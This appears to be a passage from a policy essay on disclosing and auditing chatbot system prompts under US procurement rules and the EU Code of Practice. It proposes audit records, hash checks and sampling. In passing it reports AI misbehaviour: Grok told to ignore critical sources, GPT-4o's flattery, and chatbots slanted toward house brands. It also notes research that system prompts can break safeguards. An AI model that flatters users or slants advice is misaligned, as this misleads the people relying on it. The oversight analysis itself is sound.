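Neumann and colleagues object that the memorandum lists prompts separately from evaluations, as if reading the wording were enough. The objection is partly fair, because although an agency can request both the prompt and the test results, the memorandum doesn't require the vendor to test the prompt it discloses. A footnote suggests that agencies consider asking for updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components, but it is unclear whether a reworded instruction would count. Hickok (2026) adds that the memorandum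 lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides only weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The order and the memorandum bind agencies and affect vendors only through contracts. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must put the principles into new contracts but need to revise old ones only where practicable, and national security systems are exempt. A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay to shut the system down. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. None of this applies to the shop, because the order covers only federal purchases.

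The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has since written its own contract clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the June 2026 draft, which listed system prompts, training data and fine-tuning as ways to introduce ideological content. The draft also allowed the government to test a contractor's model at any time, without warning and with its own questions. Contractors would have had to give 30 days' notice of a planned material change, such as a new model. They would also have had to report within seven days any change that they found might materially increase bias or reduce truthfulness, which could include an edit to the model's instructions.

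GSA issued the clause around October 1, ahead of formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported an effective date of October 19. GSA incorporated some public comments, so the final terms may differ from the June draft. If the final clause kept the unannounced tests, they are a significant addition to the 2025 rules, because they measure what a model does whatever its prompt contains.

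### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that deals with system prompts. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

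That chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to the most advanced models. Signatories agree to write a report for the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, before they put such a model on the market. The report must explain how the company intends the model to operate, including its principles, how it should prioritize instructions, the topics it should refuse, and "the system prompt". Internal and external evaluators should also receive the prompt where it is relevant to their tests. The public gets at most a summary of the report, from which companies can remove sensitive commercial information. OpenAI and Google have therefore agreed to give the AI Office prompts that they don't show their users.

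The Code refers to one system prompt, although providers use the same model in several products. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that a company must submit the prompts for all its own products that use the model. For example, Grok 4's chat prompt tells the model to take a nonpartisan viewpoint on certain political questions, but the prompt for outside developers does not. An official who saw only the chat prompt could overestimate the protection in other products. Chan also suggests that officials check submitted prompts against extracted ones for major inconsistencies. This is Chan's interpretation, not an official ruling. Chan doesn't think the requirement covers other developers' prompts, so the shop's prompt would be exempt.

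The Code requires an updated report to include a changelog with a version number, a date, and an explanation of what changed and why. A company must also update its report if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Neumann and colleagues therefore overstate the gap when they write that the Code requires no change logs and has nothing to trigger a new evaluation when a prompt changes.

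But most instruction edits wouldn't meet that condition. Otherwise, a company must send the AI Office a new report on its most capable models only every six months, and it can skip the report if a model's abilities and tendencies haven't changed. xAI's three edits of July 2025 could all have fallen between two reports. The Code is therefore better suited to checking the prompt at launch than to finding out what a chatbot's instructions were at a particular time.

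The main change since 2025 is enforcement. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not demand information or access to a model, or order a recall, until August 2, 2026. Companies that didn't sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act, and Chan notes that the Commission expects them to explain how their own measures meet its requirements.

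A few other governments mention system prompts in guidance. Neumann and colleagues found that Britain's ethics framework for public sector AI asks project teams to document their system prompts. A draft guide from Singapore goes further by proposing tests of how a prompt affects a chatbot's behavior, such as whether it discloses private data or blocks too much.

### What 287 papers claim

Neumann and colleagues also examined whether research supports rules of this kind. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work from 2022 to 2025 and found 923 records. They read 373 papers in full and kept 287 that made a distinct claim about what system-level instructions can do. They sorted the claims into eight goals:

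- alignment, or getting the model to act on people's values
- accessibility, or letting people control a model in ordinary language
- adaptability to a role, subject or organization
- performance on tasks
- stability, or consistent behavior
- security against attacks
- implementation, or how to write and maintain prompts
- auditability, or how to make prompts visible and traceable

For each goal, some papers claimed success and others reported failures or obstacles. Many present personas as a core use of system prompts, but one found that the effect of personas "might largely be random". Some found that defensive instructions block a large share of attacks, while others found that a system prompt alone can break a model's safeguards. Researchers also disagree on whether long prompts work better than short ones.

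The review shows that a regulator can't rely on the literature for a general claim that writing a value into a prompt will produce the matching behavior. It gives no estimate of how often prompts work, because it collected claims without combining the measured effects. Findings that seem to contradict each other may both be correct for the models tested. The review's coverage also ends in 2025, before many current models came out.

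### A false sense of control

Neumann and colleagues argue that rules focused on prompts can create a "false sense of control", in which policymakers believe they have dealt with a risk when they haven't. Suppose an inspector reads the shop's published prompt, finds nothing about house brands, and concludes that the chatbot gives neutral advice. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. A reader can tell from the text what its author intends.
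2. A reader can predict from the text what the model will do.
3. The published text is the text that the model receives.

Neumann and colleagues say that current policy assumes the premises about intent and prediction, and conclude that neither reliably holds. They don't separately list the assumption that the published text matches the deployed text, but their warnings about hidden layers and frequent edits give reason to doubt it too.

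The premise about intent is the strongest of the three. It is hard to find an innocent reading of the instruction for Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. But a prompt's wording can cover more than its author intended. An inspector who read "Recommend only products that we sell" might conclude that the shop wanted to withhold first-aid advice. A company that expects an inspection could also add "Be neutral on political questions" to the prompt to satisfy the inspector, and do nothing about a slant that came from training. Neumann and colleagues call this a "compliance illusion".

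Predicting a prompt's effects from its text is much less reliable. OpenAI ruled out the line that looked like the obvious cause of GPT-4o's flattery, and nothing in the quoted parts of the Nerdy prompt suggested goblins. Anthropic didn't foresee how its own word limits would affect Claude Code. Some instructions have more predictable effects, such as those about which side the agent should favor in Anthropic's farming experiment. A reader can often guess which way an explicit preference will shift the answers, but needs a test to find out by how much.

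Published system prompts do not always match the deployed ones, even at Anthropic and xAI, which publish the most. Anthropic has left some versions of Claude's prompt unpublished, and Grok's repository is missing lines that were in its deployed prompt.

Finding a slanted line in a system prompt is much stronger evidence that a chatbot is slanted than finding none is that it isn't. Suppose 100 of 1,000 shopping chatbots favor the house brand, 30 because of a line in the prompt and 70 because of training or the catalogue. If every shop publishes its prompt honestly, an inspector will find the 30. Of the other 970, 70 still favor the house brand, so a prompt with no slanted line lowers the chance of a slant only from 10% to about 7%.

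Neumann and colleagues add that better models alone can't solve the problem. They are right about unpublished layers and slants from training, which would remain however well a model followed its prompt. But training models to follow instructions more reliably would make the prompt a better guide to their behavior.

### What outsiders can do with a published prompt

The example of the 30 shops is a good argument for disclosure. A company that has to publish its prompt must keep any deliberate slant out of the prompt, disclose it, or publish a false version. The last option is risky because an employee, or a copy of the real prompt extracted from the chatbot, may expose it.

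Disclosure also lets outsiders run their own tests. A researcher can send the same questions to a model with the published prompt, with that prompt minus one line, and with no prompt. This is practical for Claude because developers can use the model without the prompt from Anthropic's apps, and a researcher can add the published version. The test won't include the apps' unpublished instructions or tools. If the answers differ clearly from those in the app, one of these missing parts may be responsible, and the researcher can ask Anthropic a specific question.

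Neumann and colleagues note that companies may want to keep prompts confidential to protect proprietary information and to prevent attackers from using the text to get around safeguards. Giving the prompt only to officials and evaluators, as under the European Code, largely avoids both problems. But other researchers then can't repeat the tests, and users have to trust that the officials examined the prompt carefully.

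Neumann and colleagues want disclosure to be the start of an evaluation in which evidence about a chatbot's behavior counts for more than the text of its system prompt. Their criticism therefore applies most strongly to rules that an organization can satisfy by handing over a document.

### What an audit record should hold

Neumann and colleagues recommend that developers document the reason for each prompt change and set clear test thresholds that a prompt must meet before release. They also found papers reporting that companies edit prompts so often that it becomes hard to reconstruct which version was active at a given time. An auditor should be able to start from a single reply and find everything that went into it. For the shop's edit to the line about recommending its own products, the record might contain:

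| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Layers | Shop's prompt, version 14; descriptions of six tools; catalogue of March 2; provider's system message, contents unknown |
| Dates | 5% of customers from March 3 at 9:00; all customers from March 10 at 9:00 |
| Model | Exact version, temperature and reasoning setting |
| Edit | Old and new wording, reason, author and approver |
| Tests before release | Replies naming a rival's product: 2.0% of 3,800 with the old prompt, 2.1% of 3,800 with the new one. Injury replies without cold water: 31% of 400 with the old prompt, 2% of 400 with the new one |
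| Results after release | Failure rate in monitored replies, complaints, and any return to version 13 |

The reply counts matter because "passed" could describe a test of 20 conversations or 20,000. The results apply only to the recorded combination of model and prompt. If the provider updates the model on April 1, the shop needs new tests even though its prompt is the same.

The shop can't record provider instructions that it isn't allowed to read. The provider could instead attach a version number to each reply and keep the text of each version for regulators. If the chatbot's behavior suddenly changed, the shop would then at least know whether the instructions had changed too.

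The record also has to match what the model received. To check this, the shop's program can compute a hash of the fixed part of every request. A hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single character. If the hash doesn't match an approved version, the program raises an alarm. A check like this could have caught the old instructions that reached Grok in July 2025, if it had run on the assembled text just before the model received it.

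The shop can publish the codes with their dates and keep the wording confidential. A regulator who later obtains the wording can recompute the code and confirm the shop hasn't rewritten the text. But a published code doesn't prove the shop ever used that text, so an auditor should also inspect a random sample of logged requests. The shop can store the instructions separately from customers' messages so the auditor doesn't need to read private conversations.

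A random sample is likely to catch a lasting discrepancy but can easily miss a brief one. If 1% of requests used an unrecorded prompt, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. The old instructions in Grok were live for 16 hours, or about 0.18% of a year. If requests arrived at a steady rate, a sample of 300 from the whole year would have only a 42% chance of including one from those hours, and the auditor would need about 1,640 for a 95% chance. The shop's program should therefore check every request, while the auditor tests that an altered prompt sets off the program's alarm.
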